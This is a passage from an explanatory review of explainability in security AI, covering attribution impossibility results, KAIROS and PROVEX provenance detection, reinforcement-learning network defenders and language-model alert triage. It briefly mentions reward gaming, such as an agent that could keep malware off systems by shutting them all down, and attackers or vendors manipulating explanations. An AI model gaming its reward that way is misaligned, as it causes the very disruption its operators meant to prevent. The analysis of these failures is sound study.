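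One of Warnecke's examples shows why plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. VulDeePecker correctly flags code that copies 100 characters into a space for 50. LIME highlights the copying command, where the overflow happens. Integrated gradients highlights an earlier command that fills the source text with characters, but LIME counts that command as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation because it points to the bug. But VulDeePecker may have flagged the code because of the earlier command, in which case integrated gradients would give the more faithful explanation.

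### What attributions cannot establish

Better software might reduce some of these disagreements, but mathematicians have also found limits that no implementation can remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a person can tell from an attribution how a model's output would change if one feature were somewhat different. For example, an analyst might want to know whether a machine with slightly fewer connections would still have triggered an alert.

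Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. First, the credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the reference data. Second, if a model only adds up the separate effects of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get alone.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the input and some reference data lies outside the range the question is about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way within that range and to follow straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do.

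Under these conditions, take any two different behaviours within the range, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the rule's worst success rate over all models with one behaviour, and specificity its worst success rate over all models with the other. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

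A feature's SHAP credit does not measure how the score would change if the feature's value changed. Suppose a detector's only feature is the number of connections a machine makes per minute. The SHAP credit is then the machine's score minus the average score across machines. Consider three such detectors that each give 0.5 to a machine making 50 connections. Detector A gives every machine 0.5, so the average is also 0.5 and the credit is zero. Detector B gives 0.5 to machines with 40 to 60 connections and 0.1 to all others. If a fifth of the machines are in that range, the average is 0.18 and the credit is 0.32. Detector C's score rises steadily from 0.3 at 40 connections to 0.7 at 60, and its average happens to be 0.5, so the credit is zero. If the machine made 45 connections instead, its score would stay the same with detectors A and B but fall to 0.4 with detector C.

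The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, and it doesn't apply to linear models or to features that are only present or absent, like Drebin's. A network trained on real data could be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets, none of them from security. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

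The researchers recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that, if the score can't change faster than the feature, five runs are enough to find out with more than 90% certainty whether changes of up to 5% in one feature can move the score by at least 1%. For ten features changing together, it takes about 20,000 runs. A SOC can do this even with a vendor's detector, as long as the vendor allows enough queries, and the result is easier to interpret than a bar chart. The altered input still has to be something that could occur in reality.

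Another limit arises when features are strongly correlated. A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states that no feature ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which roughly means that several models fit the data about equally well but rely on different features.

Data on malicious PDF files, for example, contain two nearly identical counts of JavaScript elements. One network might rely mainly on the first count and an equally accurate network on the second. A ranking of the two counts must then either change between the networks or be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves their order open. The researchers checked their proof by computer, which rules out errors of logic but can't show how often the condition holds in a SOC.

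Security features tend to overlap, so model updates may often change the order of the reasons given, even when the threat stays the same. Sandia's maintainers updated their models weekly or monthly, and each update could have this effect. A display could avoid this by grouping overlapping features, for example under "contains JavaScript".

### Explanations as evidence

Attackers can manipulate explanations too. Researchers have shown that altering an input can change its explanation but not its verdict, or change its verdict while the explanation still looks normal. Whoever controls a model can also hide what it relies on. According to Warnecke and colleagues, none of the six methods is robust against such manipulation. They add that the known attacks require access to parts of the system and would need further work to succeed on programs and files, which stop working if changed carelessly.

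An attribution is therefore weak evidence about an attack, especially when the attacker wrote the file being classified. An analyst shouldn't close a ticket just because the explanation lists only harmless features. A log entry from a sensor the attacker didn't control, or the result of running the file in isolation, is better evidence. An auditor who receives explanations from a vendor should be equally cautious, since the vendor controls both the model and the explanation. The auditor would need to query the model independently.

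A stored explanation that includes the details senior analysts in Rastogi's study wanted on record still documents what the analyst saw at the time, but analysts have to determine from the logs whether an attack took place.

### Finding faults in a model

Post-hoc explanations have been most useful to people looking for faults in a model. In the PDF data that Warnecke and colleagues used, JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files but only about 6% of the harmless ones, and the explanations showed that the network relied heavily on it. That is reasonable, but the network might miss malware without JavaScript. The network also used the number of pages in US letter format, which has nothing to do with security and probably reflects where the files came from.

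With Drebin's features, the network treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet access as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have all three. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had memorised peculiarities of its training data. It also cut every piece of code to 50 tokens, which removed essential parts of some. According to the paper's introduction, such artefacts occur in all four networks, but the detailed results describe them for only three. For the raw app code, the explanations instead pointed to the instructions that one malware family uses to intercept text messages and calls.

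The PDF detector classified 99.4% of its test files correctly, so its accuracy would not have revealed any of this. Statistics about the data would have shown that JavaScript was common in malware, but not that the network depended on it.

Errors in an explanation also do less damage here than in triage. A maintainer who suspects the page format can remove that feature, retrain the network and test it on files from another source. If the suspicion is wrong, the maintainer loses some time, whereas an analyst who believes a wrong explanation may dismiss a real attack. The maintainer can also compare explanations for hundreds of files, so random variation in any one matters less.

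Guo and colleagues used LEMNA in this way on their function finder. They examined functions that the network had missed and places where it had wrongly reported one, identified the bytes responsible, and added training examples to correct those errors. They report that the retrained networks performed better. The explanation only had to help them choose which examples to add, and testing the retrained network showed whether they had chosen well.

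## KAIROS and PROVEX, which explain an anomaly through the chain of events

An anomaly detector learns what is normal on a system and flags departures from it, so it can catch new kinds of attack. But an alert only means that something is unusual, and the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this a semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). For example, a detector could flag both a payroll clerk who logs in at midnight before a tax deadline and an intruder who logs in at midnight with the clerk's password.

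Feature attribution can show that the hour made the login unusual, but not who was logging in. Another approach is to show the analyst what happened on the machine before and after the unusual event.

### How KAIROS scores an event

*Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that works on a provenance graph, a record of which processes, files and network connections acted on one another, and when. The operating system logs these events, and KAIROS turns each one into a time-stamped link from the process that acted to the object it acted on. There are nine kinds of event. A process can start, close or clone another process; read, write, open or execute a file; and send or receive data over a network connection. On the payroll laptop, the graph would link the word processor to the command-line tool, and the tool to the web address and the downloaded file.

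KAIROS trains a neural network only on activity that is assumed to be harmless. For each new event, the network receives the recent events around the two objects involved and a summary of each object's history. It then estimates how likely each of the nine kinds of event is. The event's anomaly score, which Cheng and colleagues call the reconstruction error, depends on the probability p that the network gave to the kind of event that occurred:

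error = −ln p

The error is about 0.1 if the network gave that kind of event a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

Single odd events are common, so KAIROS looks for connected ones. It divides time into 15-minute windows and calls an object suspicious if it was rare in the training data and takes part in an event whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average. Each window's score is the average of its high errors. KAIROS links windows that share a suspicious object and multiplies their scores, so three linked windows with scores of 4, 5 and 6 have a combined score of 120. It raises an alert if the combined score exceeds a threshold set on harmless data. An attack that keeps using the same process for an hour therefore stands out more than a single odd event.

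### What KAIROS gives the operator

Cheng and colleagues tested KAIROS on recordings of DARPA exercises in which a team attacked monitored machines. In one recording, called CADETS, 1,248 of 10.1 million events belonged to the attack. KAIROS flagged all four time windows with attack activity and one of the 175 without any.

The flagged windows contained 115,712 events, too many for anyone to read. KAIROS therefore picks out groups of closely connected high-error events and draws each as a small summary graph. The graph for the CADETS attack had 26 links between 18 objects.

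Some of KAIROS's summary graphs show harmless activity. One from CADETS centred on wget, a program that downloads files. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an administrator check whether the addresses it contacted are on a blocklist, or ask the user about the files. KAIROS thus reduces a huge log to a question that someone can answer, but only with information from outside the model. Cheng and colleagues write that administrators can easily dismiss such graphs, but report no test with administrators.

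It isn't always clear what counts as harmful, either. In another recording, nine of the 16 windows that KAIROS flagged contained no attack activity according to DARPA's account. Cheng and colleagues reclassified all nine as correct, which raised the share of correct flags from 44% to 100%. They reasoned that the attacker had already compromised the web server, even though it was serving ordinary requests again. An incident responder would probably agree, because a compromised server needs attention whatever it is doing.

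Later research is less favorable to this type of detector. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) re-implemented eight leading systems and judged them unfit for practical deployment. *ORTHRUS*, which Thomas Pasquier of the KAIROS team co-wrote, attributes the industry's reluctance to adopt these systems to the effort of investigating their output, much of which is unrelated to an attack. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that industrial data differ from DARPA's recordings.

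### What PROVEX adds

The summary graph shows what happened but not which events most influenced the neural network's output. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds three existing types of explanation method to KAIROS. It runs after an alert and doesn't change the detector.

All three methods learn a mask, which gives each link in the graph a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They differ in what they examine and which links they select:

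| Method | What it examines | What it selects | Seconds per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | The 25 events with the highest errors in each window | A small set of links that keeps the error nearly the same | 1–2 |
| GNNExplainer | Events involving up to 20 suspicious objects per window | The neighbouring links that most influenced the prediction for each event | 2–3 |
| VA-TGExplainer | The same events | The links with the highest average importance over many random masks | 3–5 |

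Dhanuka and Rastogi added VA-TGExplainer because small changes in a method's starting values could change which links it selected, especially when a log contained several routes to the same result. If either of two links would have been enough for a high score, a method that learns a single mask may pick one arbitrarily, whereas VA-TGExplainer can give both medium importance. It also calculates how uncertain each importance value is. The paper's sample output includes this uncertainty figure, but according to the text, the actual report leaves it out.

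The published formula for VA-TGExplainer has a more serious problem. It selects the mask that minimises the network's error in predicting the event that occurred, plus penalties that keep the explanation short and stable. But that error is also the anomaly score, so the method as written favours links that make the event look expected. This is nearly the opposite of explaining why KAIROS flagged it. GraphMask doesn't have this problem, because it is designed to preserve the error.

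PROVEX writes its results to a data file for other software, a short text report, and a PDF of the graph with the important links highlighted. The researchers planned a dashboard for analysts but have not built it. Without one, an analyst would have to open separate files, and Sandia's analysts rarely opened an explanation that was outside their main screen.

PROVEX would need about two to three and a half minutes to explain a window with 25 high-error events and 20 suspicious objects if it explained only one event per object and ran the methods one after another. That is fast enough for investigating an attack that lasts an hour, but too slow for deciding within seconds whether to isolate a machine.

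### A web server that starts a shell

In the paper's running example, the web server nginx starts bash, a shell that runs commands. Bash then reads the file /etc/passwd and opens a connection to an outside address. The researchers imagine a dashboard that colours these three links and adds a line of text to each. The first line would describe the start of the shell as a rare event that was critical to the alert. The second would describe a sensitive file read by an unusual process, and the third an outside connection by a process with elevated privileges.

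An analyst can check all of this without understanding the neural network. The server's logs show whether nginx started bash, its administrators know whether one of their scripts does this, and the firewall separately recorded the connection. A web server starting a shell is a well-known sign of a break-in, regardless of the model's score.

The password file is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on modern systems /etc/passwd lists user accounts but not their passwords, and ordinary programs read it all the time. Calling the file "sensitive" is a judgement about harm, which neither KAIROS nor the three explanation methods make. KAIROS only estimated how likely a read was in that context. If a text template adds the word "sensitive", a junior analyst may think the detector identified a theft.

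The password file may not have been part of the recorded attack. For the window from 11:00 to 11:15 on 6 April 2018, GraphMask's top links were nginx starting bash, bash using a file called /tmp/lib.so, and bash connecting to an outside address. In Cheng and colleagues' account of the same attack, the attacker got a shell through nginx, downloaded a program to /tmp/vUgefal and ran it with full administrator rights, then tried to spread to two other machines and to inject code into the remote-login service. They mention neither the password file nor /tmp/lib.so, although Dhanuka and Rastogi write that their own explanation matches the known attack. The example is best read as an illustration of what a report could look like.

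### How well the explanations did

Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on this one attack on one machine. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had an error above the threshold of 5.016. Cheng and colleagues counted 1,248 attack events in the entire recording, so if the two counts are comparable, at least 88% of the events above the threshold were not part of the attack.

The paper reports two measures of faithfulness for GNNExplainer. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the result is lost when the selected links are removed, was 0.82. Sufficiency, which here measures how much is lost when only those links are kept, was 0.15.

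Those are good values, but the paper defines the measures inconsistently. High sufficiency is good in the description of the method, but low sufficiency is good in the results. The results also refer to a drop in the model's probability, while the description refers to a drop in the anomaly score. If "probability" means the p in KAIROS's formula, it falls as the anomaly score rises. An event with an error of 5.016 had a probability of about 0.7%, which can't fall by 0.82, so the figures probably refer to the anomaly score.

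A simpler test is easier to interpret. The researchers removed individual links from the graph and ran the detector again:

| Removed link | GraphMask weight | Change in anomaly score | Still an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx to bash | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| bash to /tmp/lib.so | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| bash to the outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service to a log file | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
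| Task scheduler to a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

GraphMask ranks the links in the same order as their effects, which suggests that its weights reflect what the detector used. But five links from one attack are little evidence. The size of the largest effect is also puzzling, because KAIROS scores a window by averaging its high errors, of which there were thousands. One link could change the average by 78% only if the errors of many other events depended on it.

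Each of the first three rows is also a counterfactual explanation. Dhanuka and Rastogi say they did not produce such explanations, but this test already provides the material for them.

No working analysts appear to have taken part in the evaluation. The researchers compared the original alert with the PROVEX report in a qualitative case study, relying on their own judgement and "feedback from peers". They don't describe who the peers were or how many responded. They acknowledge that they did no formal user study and can't say how much faster or more accurate an investigation would become. The paper's title refers to improving analysts' trust, but the researchers did not measure trust.

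### When checkable evidence is enough

KAIROS is still an opaque model, even with PROVEX attached. But if nginx did start bash and no administrator can explain why, the SOC has a reason to investigate, even if that link contributed nothing to the anomaly score. For confirming an attack, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether the evidence is true and relevant.

It matters more when an analyst dismisses an alert. Suppose PROVEX highlights a real but unusual connection by a backup program, when the score came mainly from a shell that the web server had started. The analyst asks the backup team, gets an accurate and satisfactory answer, and closes the ticket while the attacker is still on the server. The link-removal test can help prevent this mistake, because if KAIROS still raises the alert without the backup connection, something else caused it and the analyst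 should keep looking.

A faithful explanation can also mislead. After the attack, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance activity, and PROVEX correctly reported the links that made it unusual. Dhanuka and Rastogi concede that such an explanation might make a false alarm seem justified, although an analyst who recognises the maintenance job could also use it to spot the detector's mistake.

The semantic gap also includes the opposite case, where harmful events look ordinary. In another DARPA attack, the Firefox browser exchanged data with two of the attacker's addresses. KAIROS left both out of its summary graph, because browsers contact outside addresses all the time and these events had low errors. A responder who blocked only the addresses in the graph would miss those two. PROVEX would probably miss them too, since it starts from the events with the highest errors.

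The check also has to be independent of the detector's own data. Looking up a highlighted link in the audit log only confirms that KAIROS read the log correctly. Cheng and colleagues assume that the log is intact, but the CADETS attacker ran a program with full administrator rights, which often allow an intruder to alter logs on the same machine.

Acting on the highlighted links automatically is riskier still. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a similarly named system, PROVX, which searches for the smallest set of links whose removal would cancel a detector's alert. Those links are then candidates for blocking, for example by stopping a process. On average, removing the links it chose reversed the detector's verdict in only about 46% of cases. Even when the verdict is reversed, blocking those links might not stop the attack, since the attacker may have another route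 that the detector never used. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts use the list to decide what to block, and that no system block the links on its own.

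## Reinforcement-learning agents that defend a network on their own

Wu and colleagues wanted an analyst to decide what to block. Other researchers train agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions, to make such decisions themselves. In a joint report that draws on interviews with 23 experts, the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe reinforcement learning as the leading approach. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The two organisations found no such system in operational use, although their survey of the field runs only to 2023.

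### How an agent learns to defend a network

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so developers don't let it practise on a live network. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two substitutes. A simulated network is code that tracks each machine's condition, while an emulated network consists of virtual machines.

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained their agents in CybORG, a simulator built by Australian defence researchers. The simulated network belongs to a manufacturing plant and has 13 machines. The attacker starts on an office computer and tries to reach the operational server, which the plant depends on. The attacker and defender take turns.

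The state is the true condition of every machine, which the defender can't see in full. The defender instead receives a 52-bit observation, with four bits for each machine that record whether the attacker appears to have scanned or exploited it and what access the attacker has. The defender then chooses an action, which can be monitoring the network, examining a machine's processes, stopping malicious ones, restoring the machine to an earlier clean condition, or setting up a decoy service. This simulator doesn't let the defender isolate a machine, but some other designs do.

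After each turn, the simulator calculates a reward. In CybORG, the defender's rewards are all penalties, so a perfect score is zero:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The attacker has administrator rights on an ordinary machine | −0.1 per turn |
| The attacker has administrator rights on a server | −1 per turn |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| The defender restores a machine | −1 |

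The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and here it is a neural network. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, and r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in this turn and the next two. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Foley and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a penalty 50 turns away counts about 60% as much as one now.

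An agent can learn these values by correcting its own forecasts. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, give the standard rule, in which s′ is the next situation and α sets the size of the correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the agent estimates the value of restoring a server at −4. It restores the server, receives the penalty of 1, and reaches a situation where the best action has a value of −2. The new estimate is −1 + 0.99 × (−2) = −2.98, which is 1.02 higher than the old one. If α is 0.1, the value rises from −4 to about −3.9. Foley's agents use a related method that adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than average.

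### Why an action is harder to explain than an alert

Defending agents are hard to explain mainly because they act on forecasts, not because their neural networks are large. CSET counted 20,938 parameters in the agent that won the second in a series of competitions run in CybORG. That is less than a third as many as in Warnecke's PDF detector, which only had to judge files that already existed.

In CybORG, the defender loses 0.1 points for each turn that an attacker has administrator rights on an office computer. Restoring the computer carries an immediate 1-point penalty, which would take ten turns to make up for if only that computer mattered. However, the attacker could use it to reach the operational server, where a disruption carries a 10-point penalty. If restoring the computer makes one such disruption 20 percentage points less likely, it prevents an average loss of 2 points and is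 worth doing immediately.

In that case, the agent restores the office computer to prevent an event it forecasts on a different machine. An analyst can't look that event up in a log because it hasn't happened, and it never will if the action works. The forecast also depends on what the agent will do next, because restoring the computer may only be worthwhile if the agent then sets up a decoy.

The outcome doesn't prove whether the agent's decision was right either. A sound action can fail by bad luck, and if no attack follows an isolation, the isolation may have worked or there may have been no attacker.

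An agent's forecasts also depend on the attackers it trained against. One of Foley's agents trained against an attacker that heads straight for the operational server. The agent lost an average of 13 points per run against that attacker, but 270 against one that explores the network more widely. A faithful explanation of its actions against the second attacker would have described badly wrong forecasts.

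### Comparing isolation with monitoring

A responder who finds that the agent has disconnected a payroll laptop from the network will probably ask why the agent didn't just keep monitoring it. A contrastive explanation answers such a question by comparing the chosen action with a specific alternative.

This is easier if the developer defines the reward as a sum of parts, such as security and downtime, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. With invented values for the laptop, the comparison looks like this:

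| Action | Security | Downtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| Monitor the laptop | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Difference** | **+6** | **−3** | **+3** |

Isolation leads by 3 points because it scores 6 points better on security and 3 points worse on downtime. If the agent always chooses the action with the highest total, this explanation is faithful, because these numbers determined the choice.

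The parts add up correctly only if the program calculates them all for the same later actions. If it calculated the security value as though the agent would always put security first, and the downtime value as though the agent would always keep machines running, the total would combine values from two different policies instead of giving the value of the one the agent follows.

A manager can use the table without understanding neural networks. If downtime counted twice as much, isolation would score 8 − 6 = 2, the same as monitoring. The choice therefore depends on whether an hour without the laptop is more than twice as harmful as the developer assumed, which may well be true on payday.

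The table doesn't show how the neural network arrived at the +8. The developer could divide it further, for example into 5 points for protecting the file server and 3 for protecting passwords, but each part would also be a forecast. The SOC can later compare the forecast of 3 points of downtime with what happened. It can't check the security forecast this way, because nobody sees what the attacker would have done if the laptop had stayed connected. In a simulator, a maintainer can test both forecasts by starting many runs from the same situation, half with isolation and half with monitoring.

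The table also does not show whether the rewards make sense. CSET describes an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it could achieve by turning them all off. That agent's table would have no column for downtime, and a maintainer should notice that it is missing.

Other contrastive methods answer "why" and "why not" questions by building a causal model of the agent's environment. Goel and colleagues consider these methods computationally demanding and hard to use when the environment is complex.

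### What Foley's defence agents relied on

Foley and colleagues used explanations both before and after training. Before training, they recorded what CybORG's two scripted attackers did and drew their moves as graphs. The direct attacker knows the network's layout in advance, while the exploring one has to scan many machines first.

The researchers trained a specialist agent against each attacker, with a controller to choose between the specialists. In an earlier design, the controller was a neural network that, after four turns, recognised the direct attacker in 77% of cases and the exploring one in none. The graphs suggested a simple rule: if the attacker scans two different machines in the first four turns, it is the exploring one. This rule was right in all 1,000 test runs. A learned controller called a bandit, which keeps a running score of its guesses for each sequence of observations,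 was also right every time.

| Controller and specialists | Points lost to the direct attacker | Points lost to the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, earlier specialists | 18.5 | 47.6 |
| Neural network, new specialists | 13.1 | 21.2 |
| Bandit, new specialists | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| Handwritten rule, new specialists | 13.1 | 17.3 |

These are averages over runs of 100 turns. The readable rule did as well as the bandit and better than the neural network, so readability did not reduce performance here. But the task was easy, because the controller only had to tell apart two fixed scripts that the researchers could watch in advance, and real intruders aren't limited to two known types. Most of the improvement over the earlier design also came from the new specialists, which are still opaque.

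After training, the researchers withheld one type of information at a time. The specialist for the exploring attacker lost an average of 781 points per run without information about the attacker's access, compared with 18 when it had all the information. Under CybORG's penalties, a loss of nearly 8 points per turn is possible only if the attacker disrupted the operational server for part of the run. The specialist lost 45 points without information about scans.

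SHAP also ranked access first and scans second in importance for this agent. According to the paper, access mattered most to all the agents. However, one of the two specialists trained against the direct attacker performed worst when scan information was withheld.

Foley and colleagues asked whether the agents were defending the network or exploiting a quirk of the reward. They conclude that the agents are "aware" that they need to remove attackers. The tests support only the weaker claim that the agents' performance depended on knowing where the attacker had access. The performance of an agent that restores far more machines than necessary could depend on the same information.

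A responder also can't tell from a ranking of three types of information why the agent restored a particular server. The study involved no operators, and the researchers tested the agents only in simulation, although CybORG also offers an emulated network. The explanations mainly helped the researchers, who used the attack graphs to build a better controller.

### Watching an agent while it learns

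Goel and colleagues also wrote for developers, but they explained agents that attack networks, which companies can use to test their defences. They trained these agents in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, on networks of 12 to 500 machines. Their framework records what happens during training instead of explaining the finished agent.

It does this on two levels. On the strategic level, it divides an attack into an early and a late phase, based on the share of machines the agent has compromised, and compares the agent's behaviour in the two. On the tactical level, it tracks the action values and the forecast error, which is the bracketed term in the learning rule above. If one action's value pulls away from the rest, the agent is developing a preference. A sudden jump in the error means something unexpected happened. If the policy gives nearly all the probability to a few actions, it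 may have collapsed into a habit.

Total reward can hide such problems. The researchers give the example of an agent that keeps making low-value connections, which increases its reward without advancing the attack. They also tested prioritised experience replay, which makes an agent learn more often from experiences with large prediction errors. In large networks it could make learning worse, although developers commonly assume that it speeds learning up. The overall performance figures did not reveal this harm.

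Goel and colleagues expect the framework to work for defending agents too, where it might show that an agent routinely restores every machine. But they tested it only on attacking agents in simulation, and they acknowledge that no practitioners have evaluated it. The framework also needs access to the training process, which a SOC that buys a finished agent would not have.

### A score that decides whether an action runs

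In most designs, an explanation has no effect on what the system does. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes a system in which a poor explanation can stop an action.

The system first learns a graph of causes and effects from past security records. It uses the graph to build a roadmap of permitted steps, so that it can't go straight from a first alert to "threat mitigated" without gathering evidence. Two agents then choose among the permitted actions. One earns its largest rewards for stopping threats and the other for preventing unjustified disruption. The system measures how far their preferences differ and calculates an explainability-transparency score between 0 and 1:

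score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1. Clarity is high when a few features dominate the feature attribution and small changes to the input don't change the ranking of actions. Completeness is high when the agent's training included many similar situations. Confidence is high when the agent's value estimate is stable and the two agents agree. If the score is too low or the agents disagree too much, a person decides.

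Because the score is an average, a clear explanation can make up for low confidence in the decision. If the three weights are equal, clarity of 0.95, completeness of 0.90 and confidence of 0.25 give a score of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.65, the action would go ahead unless the separate test for disagreement stopped it. The score can also reward a clear explanation of a bad reason. An agent that relied almost entirely on an irrelevant feature, like the page format in Warnecke's PDF detector, would do well on the part of clarity that rewards a short list of features. Completeness partly offsets this, because it also rewards a more varied attribution.

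A more basic problem is that the published procedure lists the step "simulate or execute" before the step that calculates the score. If a developer followed that order on a live network, the laptop would already be offline when the score showed that the system's reasons were too weak. The system has to calculate the score first, or try the action in a simulation before carrying it out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory attacks on internet-connected devices. It detected 96.1% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. These figures measure how well it separated attacks from harmless traffic, but not whether it chose good responses. The test involved no operators or live network, and the researchers say their results are not evidence that the system is ready for deployment.

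The system's alerts were correct 99.7% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was 1.8%, so roughly 85% of the test cases must have been attacks. If only 10 of 10,000 events were attacks, as in the earlier base-rate example, only about 5% of its alerts would be correct.

The evidence for the score is thin. Zhang and colleagues report that high scores coincided with strong evidence and agreement between the agents, but they give no measured scores. Some of this match is automatic, because agreement is part of the score. When they removed components of the system one at a time, the false-alarm rate rose to 59.4% without the causal model and to 21.2% without the cautious agent. They did not test the system without the score, so its contribution is unknown.

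They also prove that a gate can't increase the number of wrongful disruptive actions. This is true of anything that only blocks actions, including a gate that blocks all of them. The proof doesn't show how many real attacks would continue while the system waited for a person.

### When the response can't wait

CSET and its partner found that the agent that won the second CybORG competition took an average of 0.97 milliseconds to choose an action. It could make about 31,000 choices in the 30 seconds that an analyst might need to read an explanation. The report concludes that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step.

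Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve the response. The day before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it released HermeticWiper, malware that deletes software computers need to start. Engineers analysed it within hours and published ways to recognise it, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. Other attacks are slower, because copying large files takes time and intruders may hold back to avoid detection. A SOC can leave more decisions about these attacks to people.

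If the agent has to act within seconds, people can't read an explanation in time to approve the action, but they still need one to reverse mistakes, review decisions and improve the agent.

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) makes every action temporary and reversible so that such mistakes can be undone. The framework is for a gateway that protects devices such as cameras and thermostats. A detector estimates the risk of each connection, and a controller can then slow the traffic, block it for a limited time, quarantine the device or call an administrator. Devices such as bedside monitors get stricter safeguards, because cutting them off by mistake could do serious harm.

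Tolay points out that feature attributions take time and computing power, so the framework keeps detection, explanation and policy out of the part of the system that handles each packet. There, a small program in the operating system's kernel passes or drops packets according to a table that the controller updates. The administrator reads an explanation in ordinary terms, for example that a camera tried to connect to an unusually large number of addresses. The paper is a proposal without measurements, and it uses a traffic detector instead of a reinforcement-learning agent, but the same separation would also suit an agent.

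Time limits on isolation can greatly reduce the downtime caused by false alarms. Suppose a system isolates 100 harmless machines a day, as in the earlier example. If each stays offline for two hours until someone checks it, the organisation loses 200 machine-hours a day. If each isolation ends after ten minutes, it loses about 17. But a real attacker also regains the connection after ten minutes, unless the system renews the isolation or a responder steps in. The explanation therefore has to reach the responder well before the limit expires.

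Some actions can't be reversed. If an agent wipes the clerk's laptop, explaining why won't recover unsaved work or traces of the attack. Operators need to approve such actions first, even if waiting gives the attacker more time. Like Mohsin and colleagues, CSET suggests matching an agent's autonomy to the action's complexity and risk.

A program can compute an attribution for a later review, even months after the agent acted, if the system kept a complete record of the observation, the value of each available action and the exact version of the model. The response therefore doesn't have to wait for an explanation. If the record had the wrong version, the program would explain a different model from the one that acted.

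The same records help the maintainer tune the agent. Suppose the agent usually forecasts 3 points of downtime for an isolation, but the actual figure averages 9. With the correct figure, isolating the payroll laptop would have scored 8 − 9 = −1, and monitoring would have scored higher, at 2. One isolation that causes more downtime than forecast could be bad luck, but the same error across hundreds of isolations shows that the forecast needs correcting.

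### What the experts required

From the interviews, CSET compiled six requirements for a trustworthy system:

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | The system keeps working as threats change |
| Auditability | It records its decisions, actions and reasons so that people can review them later |
| Directability | Operators can redirect or stop it |
| Observability | Operators get enough current information to understand the situation and judge the system's performance |
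| Security | Attackers can't steal or compromise the agent |
| Transferability | It works on real networks that differ from the one it trained on |

Only auditability explicitly requires a record of the agent's reasons. The report calls for these records partly to show that actions were lawful and proportionate, which is separate from any legal duty of human oversight. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reasons could be the action values, while an agent built on a language model can write its reasons in words, though this creates other problems.

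Explanations contribute less to the other requirements. They can help a maintainer notice that an agent is performing badly on a new network, but they can't make it perform well. The structure of the neural networks in the agents that CSET examined also fixed the number of machines and actions before training, so it wasn't clear how a SOC could add a new laptop to an agent's responsibilities.

Directability is also hard to achieve at this speed. An operator who takes 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press a stop button may be too late to stop the agent from isolating many machines. The SOC would have to set limits in advance, such as no more than five isolations an hour without approval.

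## Language models that triage alerts and write their own reasons

Drebin reports feature weights, and a reinforcement-learning agent can report action values. A language model can explain its verdict in ordinary sentences, which an analyst can read quickly without knowing machine learning. However, the explanation can be just as fluent when the verdict is wrong.

### How an assistant handles an alert

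The language-model assistant in the university SOC follows the same steps as the analysts there. An analyst enters a ticket number and the program retrieves the alert. The model then alternates between writing down what information is still missing and calling a tool to get it. If the alert concerns traffic to an outside address, the model looks up the address's reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and identifies the device and its owner. Finally, it drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation.

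This assistant's tools are all read-only, so a mistaken search wastes time but changes nothing on the network. Other assistants can make changes. Mohsin and colleagues gave theirs more autonomy in a simulated SOC, where analysts supervised it and reversed unintended blocks.

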